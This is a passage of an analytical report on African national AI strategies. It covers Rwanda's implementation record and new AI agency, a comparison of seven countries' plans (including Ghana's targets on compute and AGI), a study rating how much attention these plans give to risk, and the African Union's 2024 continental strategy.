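The guidelines are voluntary and Rwanda has no AI law, but its data protection law binds developers who use personal data. They must register with the National Cyber Security Authority and need its permission to store personal data outside Rwanda. The storage rule matters more in Rwanda than in a country with plenty of its own compute, because many Rwandan developers rent foreign cloud services.

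#### Skills

Universities have done much of the visible work on skills. Hanyurwimfura (2026), a professor at the University of Rwanda, reports in *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence* that the university has added AI and machine learning courses to its curricula and trains postgraduates in data science. His account is inconsistent about the AI policy, which he describes as approved in 2023 and later in the paper as "forthcoming". Carnegie Mellon University's Kigali campus offers a master's degree in AI engineering.

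The ministry's newsletter, *#TechHubChronicles* (2025), reports on Digital Ambassadors, a digital literacy programme, and Smart Ibiruhuko, which teaches coding and cybersecurity during school holidays. These programmes mostly teach skills other than AI. The government has not published the number of professionals trained in data and AI-related skills, which is the plan's main indicator for this area.

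Employers still find specialists scarce. When Mabuka looked for someone in Kigali who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language, he found two people, both fully booked for the year. This is one manager's experience, and he admits that his company would benefit from a larger supply of talent. But *Assessing Rwanda's Potential in Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Innovation*, from the UN Development Programme, also describes the pool of advanced specialists as small compared with demand, and AI literacy among policymakers and regulators as still emerging.

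Mabuka adds that training more engineers does not guarantee a larger workforce in Rwanda, because they can earn far more by working remotely for foreign companies. In 2023, however, the ministry included "skills export" among its indicators, counting it as progress when more AI professionals trained in Rwanda work elsewhere, either abroad or remotely.

#### Compute

Rwanda has extensive internet coverage but limited computing capacity. UNDP says that 4G covers more than 95% of the country's area, but that universities and start-ups often depend on expensive foreign cloud services because the country has few graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. Hanyurwimfura mentions a high-performance computer at the University of Rwanda and a national data centre that is under development. In 2023 allAfrica reported that the American company Oracle would set up cloud infrastructure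 in Rwanda, but neither UNDP nor Hanyurwimfura mentions this.

The government has not published figures on how cloud costs have changed. Rwanda still relies mainly on foreign cloud services, so it is a long way from hosting a data centre for the continent.

#### International rankings

Public data exist for one indicator, Rwanda's place in an AI readiness index, which the ministry wanted to improve. In 2024 the country ranked 78th in the world and third in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the French Embassy in Rwanda. It had risen six places in a year, and in 2021 it had ranked tenth in the region.

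However, the ranking is weaker evidence than it seems that the policy has been carried out. Rwanda placed 51st for government but 118th for infrastructure and data and 108th for technology. Hanyurwimfura attributes Rwanda's high overall position partly to its early adoption of a national AI policy, so the government is measuring the policy by a score that the policy itself helps to raise. The government also has a more detailed tool, an AI readiness and maturity framework from October 2022 with indicators for each of the six areas, but CIPIT found no published results from repeated use of it.

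#### The AI Scaling Hub

The largest known sum for AI in Rwanda has gone to a project that was not in the 2023 plan. In April 2025, at a continental AI summit in Kigali, the Gates Foundation announced that it would support four "AI scaling hubs" in Africa, which help move AI tools from trials into wide use. C4IR was to host the first. The foundation initially committed $7.5 million over three years. In October 2025 Yves Iradukunda, the minister of state for ICT, told senators that the funding had more than doubled to 25 billion Rwandan francs (about $17 million), according to The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda's AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025).

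The hub works in health, education and agriculture. Its projects include forecasting demand for medical supplies, AI-assisted diagnosis in maternal care and a platform for assessing pupils' learning. Part of the money is for local start-ups. Iradukunda expected the first applications to be in operation in 2026. In June, allAfrica reported that the government and its partners were still "supporting the development" of the projects.

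Hanyurwimfura reports that the government also announced in March 2025 that it would develop 50 AI applications across several sectors. The 2023 plan had called for prototypes of five national AI projects. There is no public count of how many of the 50 are in use.

Together, the hub's $17 million and the $1.2 million from 2023 equal about a quarter of the $76.5 million budget. This excludes spending by ministries, universities and other donors, for which nobody has published a total. Most of the traceable money came from one foreign foundation and its partners, two years after the cabinet approved the policy. These funders chose the hub's purpose, so the money probably did little for items such as teacher training or cheaper cloud services.

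CIPIT concludes that Rwanda has well-defined institutions, but that the extent of their practical effect is "not yet evidenced in the public record". That judgement is fair, although CIPIT's researchers worked only from public documents, and the ministry may hold monitoring data that it has not released. The ministry made measurement a selling point of the policy, but after three and a half years people outside government still cannot check most of its indicators.

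### The National AI Agency

Rwanda's cabinet approved a new National Artificial Intelligence Agency on 8 June 2026. The agency is meant to speed up AI development, adoption, governance and investment, according to the cabinet communiqué quoted in KT Press' *Rwanda's AI ambition takes shape as Cabinet approves new agency* (2026).

Explaining the decision, Ingabire told The New Times that Rwanda's AI work was spread over several institutions, "yet none holding a single mandate to drive AI transformation at national scale". The ministry had already created the Responsible AI Office to coordinate this work. Ingabire did not criticise the office, but a small unit inside one ministry may have lacked the authority to direct the others.

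The minister responsible for Rwanda's 2023 AI policy listed five problems for the agency to address: slow implementation, limited access to AI-ready data, insufficient computing infrastructure, difficulty in attracting talent, and too little investment in a local AI industry. The policy's three enablers were data, compute and skills, and by her account all three still held the country back three years later.

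The agency will identify uses for AI in government, help move projects beyond trials, and support research and training. It may also offer companies shared infrastructure. C4IR will continue to work on policy and test regulation, while the agency concentrates on putting AI into use. iAfrica reported that the agency would take over the responsibilities of the ministry's AI office. If so, it will presumably also become responsible for evaluating the 2023 policy.

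Mabuka wrongly called the agency "the first standalone AI institution on the continent"; Ethiopia already had a state AI institute. In October 2025, eight months before the Rwandan decision, *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) gave Ethiopia and Egypt the highest scores of the 20 countries it reviewed, partly for their strong institutions. The New Times made the narrower claim that the agency was Rwanda's first institution dedicated entirely to AI.

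Mabuka was right on the more practical point that the agency had no public budget, timetable or staff in late June. In August, technology startup founders asked for better infrastructure and more business opportunities, allAfrica reported, though one of them, Samuel Mizero of UMVA AI, called the agency timely.

On 27 October President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials, according to allAfrica. Olivier Twagirayezu, who had directed the AI Scaling Hub since 2025, became chief operations officer. Jessica Ingabire, a former analyst in the president's office with a degree in technology and policy from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became chief delivery officer, and Robert Kayinamura took charge of strategy and partnerships. The report did not mention a chief executive. Twagirayezu's appointment suggests the government wants the agency to build on the hub, which has funding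 and projects under way.

The agency's mandate includes ethics and safety, but Mugisha argues that it favours promoting AI over enforcing rules, and that the agency's authority to make companies comply is uncertain. As an example, he writes that some imported cars have self-driving features that are not certified for use in Rwanda. If a driver switched one on and caused a crash, it would be unclear who was liable under Rwandan law. Mugisha wants a separate AI law that would put duties on developers and users of high-risk systems, as the EU's AI Act does, and give the agency the power to enforce them.

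## What do the other African plans cover?

Most themes in Rwanda's policy also appear in other African governments' plans. Nearly all of these governments want to train people, improve their data and set ethical rules, and they hope to use AI on farms and in clinics, schools and government offices. They differ more over what to build at home. Egypt's government wants its own Arabic language model, Nigeria's puts more weight on collecting good data, and Ghana's wants a private laboratory that can compete with the world's leading AI companies.

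### Shared sectors, rival ambitions

African governments most often prioritise agriculture, health, education and public administration, according to the OECD. Agriculture employs 45–60% of workers across much of the continent but produces only 15–20% of GDP, so a tool that raised yields a little could help many people. Kenya's government chose all four sectors, along with security, small businesses, the creative industries and sustainability, according to Bizcommunity's *Kenya launches national strategy for responsible AI development*. Benin's government chose the same four in its January 2023 plan, according to the OECD catalogue's *National Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Strategy 2023–2027* (2026).

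Participants at the OECD's Nairobi workshop said that smallholder farmers can rarely pay for AI advice and use it only when it comes through channels they already trust, such as the government advisers who visit farms. A government that puts agriculture first will therefore probably have to pay for the service itself and keep the advisers employed.

The stated aims are also similar, and they compete. Kenya's government wants to lead its region in AI research and development, according to the International Science Council (2026). Ethiopia's government hopes to make the country a centre of excellence for Africa, as Iluobe and Selvan (2026) note in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of how African governments talk about AI. Senegal's government wants to lead West Africa, Ghana's wants the country to be the continent's main AI hub, and Nigeria's wants to lead the world in ethical and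 inclusive AI. They can't all succeed, although one country could lead in research and another in language data.

### Mauritius and Egypt, and their second plans

A working group under the Secretary to the Cabinet produced Mauritius's 2018 strategy and spent one month on consultations, according to Digital Watch's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The strategy aimed to make AI the cornerstone of the country's next development model, in the words of the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Mauritius Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy*. The group chose manufacturing, healthcare, financial technology and agriculture as its main sectors. It also looked at the ocean economy, where AI could help run ports and manage traffic, and at using energy more efficiently to cut carbon emissions, according to Gikunda and Kute's *Empowering Africa* (2024). No other African government seems to have included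 the sea in its AI plan.

Much of the rest concerned the law. The working group wanted the government to speed up an intellectual property bill and update old rules that held back mobile payments and crowdfunding. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat, the group also recommended a permanent ethics committee, changes to data protection law and an open data policy. Like the group, most later drafters have tried to loosen some rules and tighten others.

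According to the OECD, Mauritius's strategy had no robust implementation plan, dedicated funding or clear lines of accountability. The working group proposed a Mauritius Artificial Intelligence Council to oversee the work. The Mauritius Emerging Technologies Council followed, with a wider remit, and the OECD's *AI initiatives from Mauritius* describes it as only a partial follow-up.

TechAfrica News (2026) reported in April that the ministry's AI unit had launched the update the government had planned for 2026, a new National AI Strategy with a set of FAIR Guidelines. FAIR stands for fairness, accountability, inclusiveness and integrity, and responsibility, and is unrelated to the German programme FAIR Forward. TechCabal's *Mauritius' new AI policy makes ethics mandatory, not optional* describes the guidelines as the centre of the strategy. They apply from the design of an AI system until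 its owner retires it. Eight years earlier, an ethics committee had been one item on a list of recommendations.

Egypt's government has also written two plans. President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi gave the job to the National Council for Artificial Intelligence. In his foreword to the Council's *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021), he lists "indigenizing the AI industry" and strengthening Egypt's regional role as goals. The first edition had four pillars: AI in government, AI for development, training and research, and international cooperation. Gikunda and Kute doubt that it dealt adequately with human rights concerns about mass surveillance and censorship. Their doubt is reasonable, since the AI in government pillar gives the state more powerful tools.

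The second edition runs from 2025 to 2030 and has six pillars: governance, technology, data, infrastructure, ecosystem and talent. By 2030 the Council wants 30,000 AI experts, more than 250 AI start-ups and an information and communications sector that makes up 7.7% of GDP, according to the OECD's *AI initiatives from Egypt*. Arab News' *Egypt unveils updated AI strategy to boost Middle East leadership by 2030* adds a target of more than $42.7 billion for AI's own contribution to GDP. The 7.7% target is the easiest of these to check but the least informative about AI. The sector includes phone companies and ordinary software firms, so Egypt could reach the target without using much AI.

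The biggest change between the two editions is a move towards what Egyptian officials call "Sovereign AI", or systems the country builds for itself. The first edition concentrated on basic awareness and small tests, according to the OECD, while the second includes a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Egypt already has an Arabic language model called Karnak, which government offices use to process documents. Egypt's AI sovereignty is only partial, because Microsoft and the French consultancy Capgemini are helping to train tens of thousands of Egyptians and opening research centres in Cairo.

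### Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal and Ethiopia

Kenya's information ministry launched its strategy on 27 March 2025. Its three main pillars are digital infrastructure for AI, data, and research and innovation, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches National AI Strategy*. The four supporting areas are talent, governance, investment, and ethics, equity and inclusion. The ministry was unusually frank about the risks. The introduction to its *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) covers Kenya's concerns about AI before it explains why AI matters to the country. Iluobe and Selvan highlight three of these concerns: job losses, the power of large online platforms, and "data colonialism", in which foreign companies profit from a country's data and give little back.

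Nigeria's strategy is the most developed on governance. The final version, from September 2025, covers 2025–2029 and has three goals: economic growth, social inclusion and technological leadership. The communications ministry leads the work and the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) carries out much of it, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026). The 2024 version proposed national AI principles, a regulatory body and a framework for managing risk, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. Iluobe and Selvan found that the strategy includes a formal method for assessing and sorting risks. The government has designed a National AI Trust of ten experts and two ministers to raise money and oversee the work, according to the OECD.

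Nigerian officials have been more restrained about building AI. They support Atlas, a language model for the country's three main languages and Nigerian-accented English, but accept that training models as large as the world's biggest would often be a poor use of money. They prefer to collect good data and make smaller models for fields such as farming, health and law. *Two Years of Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026), from the government's AI centre, NCAIR, lists six home-grown language models and more than 6,000 hours of recorded speech.

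Senegal's 2023 strategy runs to 2028. The OECD's *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026) lists its four objectives: to support the national development plan, improve living conditions, lead West Africa and govern AI responsibly. The first is out of date, because the government elected in 2024 has replaced the previous president's development plan, the Plan Sénégal Émergent, with its own. Any plan that officials tie closely to a presidency runs this risk. In a 2026 paper for the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, Senegal's officials now describe their approach as governance, "sovereign infrastructure" and skills. The infrastructure includes a national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, and a supercomputer for scientists.

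Ethiopia's AI policy sets general directions and leaves the details to other documents. It aims to build skills, strengthen data and infrastructure, support research and promote inclusive development, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Awol, on the Ethiopian news site Shega, lists agriculture, healthcare and financial services among the sectors it covers, with uses such as remote medical consultations and factory automation. The Ethiopian AI Institute coordinates the work, and the government expects to write further rules for each sector, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Ethiopia's emerging AI in criminal justice*. In July 2024 the Institute announced that it had prepared a separate strategy and operational plans, which would be the first place to look for dates and indicators, according to the Ethiopian News Agency's *Ethiopia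 Gives Priority to Enhance National Capacity in AI* (2024).

Mauritania's draft for 2024–2029 is more modest than any of these. It aims to make the country an active participant in AI, and the draft's five priorities include improving people's skills, according to the OECD. It also acknowledges weak competitiveness, gaps in innovation and a need to modernise how the state manages its data.

### Ghana's numbers

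Ghana has the most ambitious targets. The *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), from the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations, replaces an earlier strategy that the OECD lists for 2023–2033. The new strategy covers the years to 2035, and President John Mahama launched it in April 2026. It has eight pillars and eight target sectors, including healthcare, agriculture, energy, culture, and land and natural resources. Education is the subject of the first pillar but is not a target sector.

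The ministry expects AI to contribute 500 billion cedis to the economy by 2035. That is more than a third of Ghana's 2025 GDP, which MyJoyOnline puts at about 1.4 trillion cedis. By then the ministry also wants ten Ghanaian AI companies worth over a billion dollars each, and a private laboratory working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The laboratory would have more than 10 billion cedis (about $1 billion) in funding and be modelled on the Chinese company DeepSeek.

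The computing target is the hardest to believe. The ministry wants public and private computers in Ghana to reach a combined 10^21 operations per second by 2027 and 10^25 by 2035. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15, so Ghana would need the equivalent of about a million H100s next year and ten billion by 2035. To power them, the ministry wants the country's energy capacity to grow by a factor of about 3.2 to 10 every year. Even at the slower rate, capacity would be about 300 times larger after five years. Ghana has roughly 5 gigawatts of generating capacity today, and 300 times that is more than the United States has.

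The ministry also wants a trillion tokens of Ghanaian data by 2030 (a token is a word or part of a word). Anyone could use 20% of it, but the rest would be open only to people who prove with a national identity card that they are Ghanaian. This would give local developers an advantage, but it goes against the OECD's advice that governments treat collections of African-language text as shared public goods. Another proposal is GhanaChat, a language model trained on government data. Every agency would have to use it, so that officials stop passing confidential information to foreign systems.

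The mixture is probably a result of how the ministry wrote the plan. It held interviews and workshops around 2022 and seems to have added newer ideas to the older text. The summary gives the mission as using "AI and AGI" for inclusive growth, but the mission statement in the body mentions only AI. The vision is for 2035 in one place and 2033 in another. One listed action is to shorten the timetable from ten years to five, but the plan still lasts ten years.

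Dates and institutions have the same problem. Nearly every action under the first six pillars is dated 2025, although the ministry finished the document in December 2025. A Responsible AI Authority was to lead the work, with quarterly monitoring and a review over three years, but the text also includes a National AI Office and a Responsible AI Office with similar duties. At the launch, the government announced plans for the Office, according to Ghana's Information Services Department. Officials could reasonably be unsure which of the three bodies is in charge.

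### The plans side by side

The table compares the seven plans on the main building blocks. For Nigeria and Senegal, it includes programmes that the governments run alongside the plan. A dash means there is no detail to report, though the plan may still cover the subject.

| Plan | Skills | Compute | Data | Local languages | Ethics | Lead institution | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
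| Mauritius, 2018 | Training recommended | — | Open data; changes to data protection law | — | Permanent committee; FAIR Guidelines added in 2026 | AI council proposed | No robust implementation plan |
| Egypt, 2025–2030 | 30,000 AI experts; teaching from grade 4 | Cloud and computing systems | Access to high-quality data | National model; Karnak in Arabic | New regulatory system | National Council for AI | Experts, start-ups, share of GDP |
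| Kenya, 2025–2030 | National AI curriculum | A main pillar | A main pillar | — | Ethics, equity and inclusion | Information ministry | — |
| Nigeria, 2025–2029 | — | Training at the largest scale judged too costly | Careful collection for priority sectors | Atlas, for three languages and Nigerian English | National principles; risk categories | Communications ministry, with NITDA | — |
| Ghana, 2025–2035 | One million young people by 2033 | 10^21 operations per second by 2027 | One trillion tokens by 2030 | Labelled datasets; a language research centre | UNESCO's recommendation; audits of AI systems | Responsible AI Authority planned | GDP, companies, investment |
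| Senegal, 2023–2028 | Training for the public | National data centre; supercomputer | — | — | One of four objectives | Telecommunications ministry | — |
| Ethiopia, 2024 | A main aim | Digital infrastructure | A main aim | — | Directions on ethics and law | Ethiopian AI Institute | Separate operational plans |

The plans differ most on languages and the models that handle them. A government can buy a foreign model and accept its weaknesses in African languages, or pay to build one. The OECD doubts that either choice works alone for most African countries. It recommends local data and a few targeted models, because much of the value comes from applications built on existing models. Nigeria's approach is close to this. Egypt's government has gone further towards building its own and has a working model, and Ghana's government wants to go furthest.

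### How much attention do they give to risk?

Iluobe and Selvan argue that African governments write far more about what AI could do for development than about its dangers. Their July 2026 study covers 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten governments and the African Union. It also covers the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the Union's strategy. The introduction mentions twelve countries, but the methods and results sections both list 13.

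They read each strategy in full and rated it on four dimensions. Tone is enthusiastic, instrumental (AI as a tool that needs managing) or cautious. Development emphasis measures how strongly a government presents AI as a way to grow the economy and improve public services. Safety measures how prominent ethics, governance and risk are, and framework depth measures how specific the plan is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

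All 13 countries scored high on development. Safety varied much more:

- **High:** Nigeria and Morocco.
- **Medium-high:** Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, along with the African Union.
- **Medium:** South Africa.
- **Low:** Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia.

Ministers' speeches and statements often cover safety less than their countries' strategies do. Of the nine countries in both parts of the study, four (Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda) scored lower for their speeches and statements than for their strategies, and only South Africa scored higher.

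Iluobe and Selvan also separate two kinds of risk. "Proximate" risks are near-term harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, biased decisions, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" risks build up over a longer time and cross borders. They include the concentration of AI power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability, dependence on foreign technology, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. The governments that discussed safety dealt overwhelmingly with proximate risks.

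They explain this partly by scarcity, since a government short of doctors and electricity has more urgent problems. Immediate harms also have identifiable victims and fit existing laws on data or elections, while it is hard to see what a ministry should do about the concentration of power.

Iluobe and Selvan partly accept the argument that governments can reasonably treat safety as a luxury until they have met basic needs, but they raise two objections. First, they argue that many of the harms are already here. In Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped to inflame ethnic tensions. Second, they argue that there is no fixed trade-off between safety and development, and that large technology companies influence which problems governments treat as urgent.

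The first answer is true but does little to rebut the scarcity argument, because governments already write about present harms. Scarcity is a better excuse for neglecting structural risks, since Mauritania's government has little influence over how a Californian company trains its models. Iluobe and Selvan make a stronger point about timing. Governments are choosing data centres, cloud suppliers and technical standards now, and these choices will be hard to reverse.

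Their own ratings also count against the luxury theory. Rwanda and Ethiopia are among the poorest countries in the sample and scored medium-high, while Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire are considerably richer and scored low. If governments gave safety more attention as they grew richer, the order should be closer to the opposite. Thirteen countries are too few to settle the matter, and the ratings are imprecise.

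It is hard to tell how reliable the ratings are. Two people coded the documents, but they don't report whether they worked separately or how often they agreed. Some ratings look odd beside other descriptions of the same plans. Responsible governance is one of the four objectives of Senegal's strategy, and Benin's strategy focuses strongly on governance and ethics, according to the OECD's catalogue, yet both scored low. Ethiopia's policy scored medium-high, but the discussion section places Ethiopia among the countries that care mostly about adoption, which matches only the rating for its speeches. Nigeria's strategy scored high, but the discussion section treats Nigeria as an intermediate case.

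Two of the four dimensions also barely distinguish the countries. Every country scored high on development, and all but Mauritania were rated "substantive" on framework depth, even though Ethiopia's policy leaves the details to other documents. Only Morocco and South Africa had a cautious tone, and neither has adopted a strategy. Caution may be easier before a government commits to a plan. Iluobe and Selvan also left out some speeches and statements because of language, which probably affected French- and Arabic-speaking countries most.

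The study's broad finding holds despite these problems, except that African governments pay more attention to dependence on foreign technology than the study suggests. Egypt's national model, Kenya's concern about data colonialism and Ghana's GhanaChat all respond to that dependence. Iluobe and Selvan are right about advanced AI, and Ghana is the best example. Its ministry wants a laboratory that builds AGI. The plan's chapter on risks covers bias, privacy, deepfakes, surveillance and job losses, but doesn't discuss how people would keep control of such a system.

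### Ghana's schools, a close reading

*Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI* (Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues, 2026) looks at Ghana's new strategy alone and examines whether it would work in places such as classrooms, which a rating of "medium-high" cannot show. The ten researchers, several of whom work at Ghanaian teacher-training colleges, collected all the strategy's references to education and sorted them under six headings: the purpose of education, teachers, curriculum and assessment, language and culture, protection of learners, and who takes part in decisions. They met weekly for about six weeks to compare their coding and settle disagreements.

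Nyaaba and colleagues found that the ministry treats education mainly as a supply of workers. The largest programme, AI Ready Ghana, is meant to train more than a million young people by 2033, from the first year of high school to the end of university or college. The ministry also wants at least 10,000 experienced AI researchers by then. Labour market surveys would shape what schools and universities teach. They connect this to earlier research on 24 national strategies, which found that governments wrote much more about training specialists ("education for AI") than about how AI changes teaching and learning ("AI for education").

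Teachers have a small part. The ministry wants to train them through the education service's ICT coordinators and existing online courses, but it does not set out what they should know about AI or give a clear role to the colleges that train new teachers. The curriculum includes coding, data science and ethics, but does not specify what pupils should learn at each age. Pupils would also learn to use AI to be more productive, but teachers get no guidance on marking essays written with a chatbot, which is an important gap in a system that depends on examinations.

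The ministry would pay people to collect, transcribe and label text and speech in Ghanaian languages so that developers could train better models. The plan does not describe how a teacher might use those models to explain a difficult idea in Twi or Dagbani to a pupil who struggles with lessons in English. It also does not address children's data, including parental consent, automated marking and software that monitors behaviour. Rural schools face a more basic obstacle, because 4G coverage averages 41% in rural areas, compared with 88% in towns.

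Nyaaba and colleagues also criticise Ghana's plan for including pictures that appear to be AI-generated without labelling them. They judged this by eye, and say so. If they are right, the lapse is much less serious than the invented references in South Africa's draft, but it is still awkward in a plan that promotes transparency.

The researchers acknowledge that they designed the six headings themselves and work in the field whose needs they found neglected. They read only the published plan, so a later document may fill some of the gaps. Marking rules may not belong in a national AI strategy at all, and Nyaaba and colleagues recommend a separate policy for education, written with teachers, parents and pupils. But the ministry gave AI Ready Ghana a start date of 2025, and if the programme goes ahead before the schools have their own policy, teachers will have to make up the rules as they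 go.

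## What does the African Union's strategy ask of its members?

In its Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, the African Union (AU) asks every member government to write a national AI strategy, set up bodies to oversee AI, train and retain specialists, and find domestic funding for the work. These requests are not binding. About 17 of the 55 member states have a national strategy so far, and the AU will hold its first review in 2027.

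### From Sharm El Sheikh to Accra

The idea of a common African approach to AI came from Egypt. When African ministers for communications and technology met in Sharm El Sheikh in October 2019, their host, Amr Talaat, called for a group of experts to develop one, according to the African Union's report of the meeting, and the ministers agreed. A draft of their statement, the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019), asks member states to form a working group to study a common African stance on AI, a training framework for the continent and a think tank that would assess joint projects.

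Accounts differ on when the group first met. DataGuidance's *African Bodies* reports a first session in Cairo on 3–4 December 2019. Intelligent CIO Africa's *Egypt hosts second meeting of African AI Working Group* calls that meeting consultative and counts an online meeting in February 2021 as the first, as do Yilma and Wodajo. The main result of the two meetings was a position paper on Africa's priorities for AI.

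Meanwhile the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, was drafting its own continental strategy. Its expert panel stemmed from a request by a different group, the ministers for education, science and technology, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa*. The experts held writing workshops from May 2022 and produced a draft with five pillars, which was due for launch in early 2023, Fawzi reported in the Egyptian Gazette. They met again in Kigali that spring to finish the text. By then the launch had moved to the AU summit of January 2024, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023).

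The AU adopted a different text, which its executive arm, the AU Commission, wrote from a short conceptual framework that ministers had approved in November 2023. The Executive Council, which represents all member states, endorsed the framework in early 2024 and told the Commission to hurry. The Commission consulted people online in April and, with technical and financial support from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, had the *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) ready for validation by 9 May. Ministers backed the strategy at an online session, according to The Guardian (Nigeria). The Executive Council adopted it in Accra on 18–19 July.

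The African Union Commission wrote the final text of the strategy in a few months, after nearly five years of preparation. The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, continued its own work and published the *AI Roadmap for Africa* in February 2025 as a complement to the strategy. African governments therefore have two continental AI documents from the African Union.

### The requests to governments

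The summary of the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists five focus areas:

- using AI for development
- reducing its risks
- building capabilities such as skills, data and compute
- cooperation within Africa and abroad
- investment

A later chapter adds a sixth heading, governance and regulation. These headings cover 15 areas for action, from AI in public services to technical standards. Agriculture, health and education are the top three sectors, much as in most national plans.

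The governance chapter is the most useful part for an official drafting a plan, because it sets out an order of work. Governments should first enforce their existing laws on subjects such as data protection, competition and whistleblowing, and amend them where AI creates new harms. Then they should look for gaps, such as a lack of protection for gig workers or of rules for approving AI as a medical device. A national strategy should follow the country's development priorities and be based on open public consultation. Governments would also need ways to assess the effects of AI systems, and continuing research led by Africans.

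The AU recommends an independent body in each country that can enforce standards and offer redress to people harmed by AI. It also recommends public registers of the AI systems in use, with details of any incidents and how to complain.

The AU looks further ahead on risk than most of its members. It asks governments to write rules for the safety of "advanced and complex AI Systems", and wants the Commission to lead Africa's part in debates on existential risks. A regional ethics board would review applications from research groups that want to build large AI systems with major effects on African societies. The AGI laboratory that Ghana's government wants would be an obvious case for its review.

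The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, 2025–2026, the AU and its members are to begin all the activities, giving most attention to national strategies, governance frameworks, fundraising and training. The AU also planned to create its advisory board on AI and designate centres of excellence in this phase. A midterm review follows in 2027, and the core projects begin in 2028.

The African Union's strategy "calls upon" members to develop national strategies, but it sets no deadline for individual governments, no target for the number of strategies and no penalty for those that have none. Some accounts make the first phase sound stricter. The news site AlgeriaTech, for example, reports that it "requires" every member state to build a national strategy, though the same article describes the document as non-binding.

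### How many have done it?

The AU's annex lists six countries that had stand-alone strategies in July 2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. The OECD's April 2026 list has 17, just under a third of the AU's 55 members, which include the Sahrawi Republic in Western Sahara.

The rise from six plans to 17 overstates the AU's influence. The OECD dates Tunisia's and Ghana's first strategies to before 2024, and Mauritania's draft dates from April 2024, so the AU's annex probably left out some existing plans. Only about six plans, those of Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, clearly came after the AU's. Nigeria's officials published their first draft within weeks of the Accra meeting, so they must have started work before it. Egypt and Ghana have replaced older plans since 2024, as the AU would want, but there is no evidence that its strategy prompted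 them.

More governments are drafting AI strategies than the OECD's list suggests. African Business' *From strategy to sovereignty* (2025) includes Namibia and Tanzania among the countries that produced plans or drafts in 2025, and the AU's annex had already named Tanzania as working on a policy.

The first phase ends this month with more than two-thirds of members lacking an adopted strategy. AlgeriaTech's middle forecast was that members would have 15 to 20 strategies on paper by the 2027 review, most without budgets or working institutions, and the count is already in that range. AlgeriaTech also expects the review to score governments, but the strategy says the review is meant only to refine the indicators and improve the work. The AU does plan a readiness index to monitor each member's progress, but in May 2026 the OECD's catalogue entry, *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*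 (2026), still listed both the index and the review as plans.

### Did the AU write it for the UN talks?

Yilma and Wodajo argue that guiding national governments was never the strategy's main purpose. They find no clear path in its text to a continental treaty or softer common rules. They look at how the strategy came about to explain why the AU wanted one. UN members began negotiating the Global Digital Compact from a first draft in April 2024, just as the AU Commission began its consultations. The AU adopted its strategy in July, together with an African Digital Compact that covered digital policy more widely, and the UN talks ended in September.

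Yilma and Wodajo rely mainly on a speech that the Commission's chairperson, Moussa Faki Mahamat, gave in Accra (*Speech of H.E. Moussa Faki Mahamat*, 2024). He told ministers that the AI strategy and the African Digital Compact would "serve as advocacy instruments" for the common African position in the UN negotiations. Yilma and Wodajo also cite the Executive Council's later decision, which asked governments to support the implementation of both documents, have their diplomats at the UN argue for the Compact, and promote the strategy in global talks on governing AI. They conclude that the strategy was not meant to be a permanent policy and "can hardly be taken as an AI governance instrument".

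The speech is weaker evidence than Yilma and Wodajo suggest. Faki Mahamat was reporting on all of the AU's business, including its budget, its nuclear energy commission and the African Games. He mentioned the strategy while describing preparations for the UN summit, so he would naturally explain how it would help there. The Council's decision is also ambiguous. In Yilma and Wodajo's own summary, the first of its three requests concerns carrying out the AI strategy, while the request about the Global Digital Compact talks mentions only the African Digital Compact.

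The history points to both purposes. A "common African stance" was first on the ministers' list in 2019, years before the UN negotiations, so diplomacy was part of the plan from the start. But the development agency described its 2023 draft as a guide for African countries, and the Executive Council's instruction to the Commission was about transforming Africa's economy and society. Talaat later said Egypt had wanted the working group to draft a strategy for the continent, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts 2nd Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

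Much of the text would also have been useless to diplomats negotiating in New York, including a proposed database of government AI projects, advice on when to teach children to code, and a timetable that continues for six years after the talks. The AU gives its members the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning the strategy into national plans. Akana and King’ori, in *The African Union’s Continental AI Strategy*, also treat it as a guide for governments writing national rules. In November 2024, after the UN talks, people from 20 AU member states met in Cairo to discuss how to implement it, according to *The OECD-African Union AI Dialogue 2.0*.

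Yilma and Wodajo acknowledge that parts of the text support this reading. Their argument explains the strategy's timing well, but its contents less well. The UN calendar is the most likely reason the Commission finished in months what others had failed to finish in years. The strategy itself seems to be a guide for national governments, which the AU rushed to finish because it also wanted something to show at the UN.

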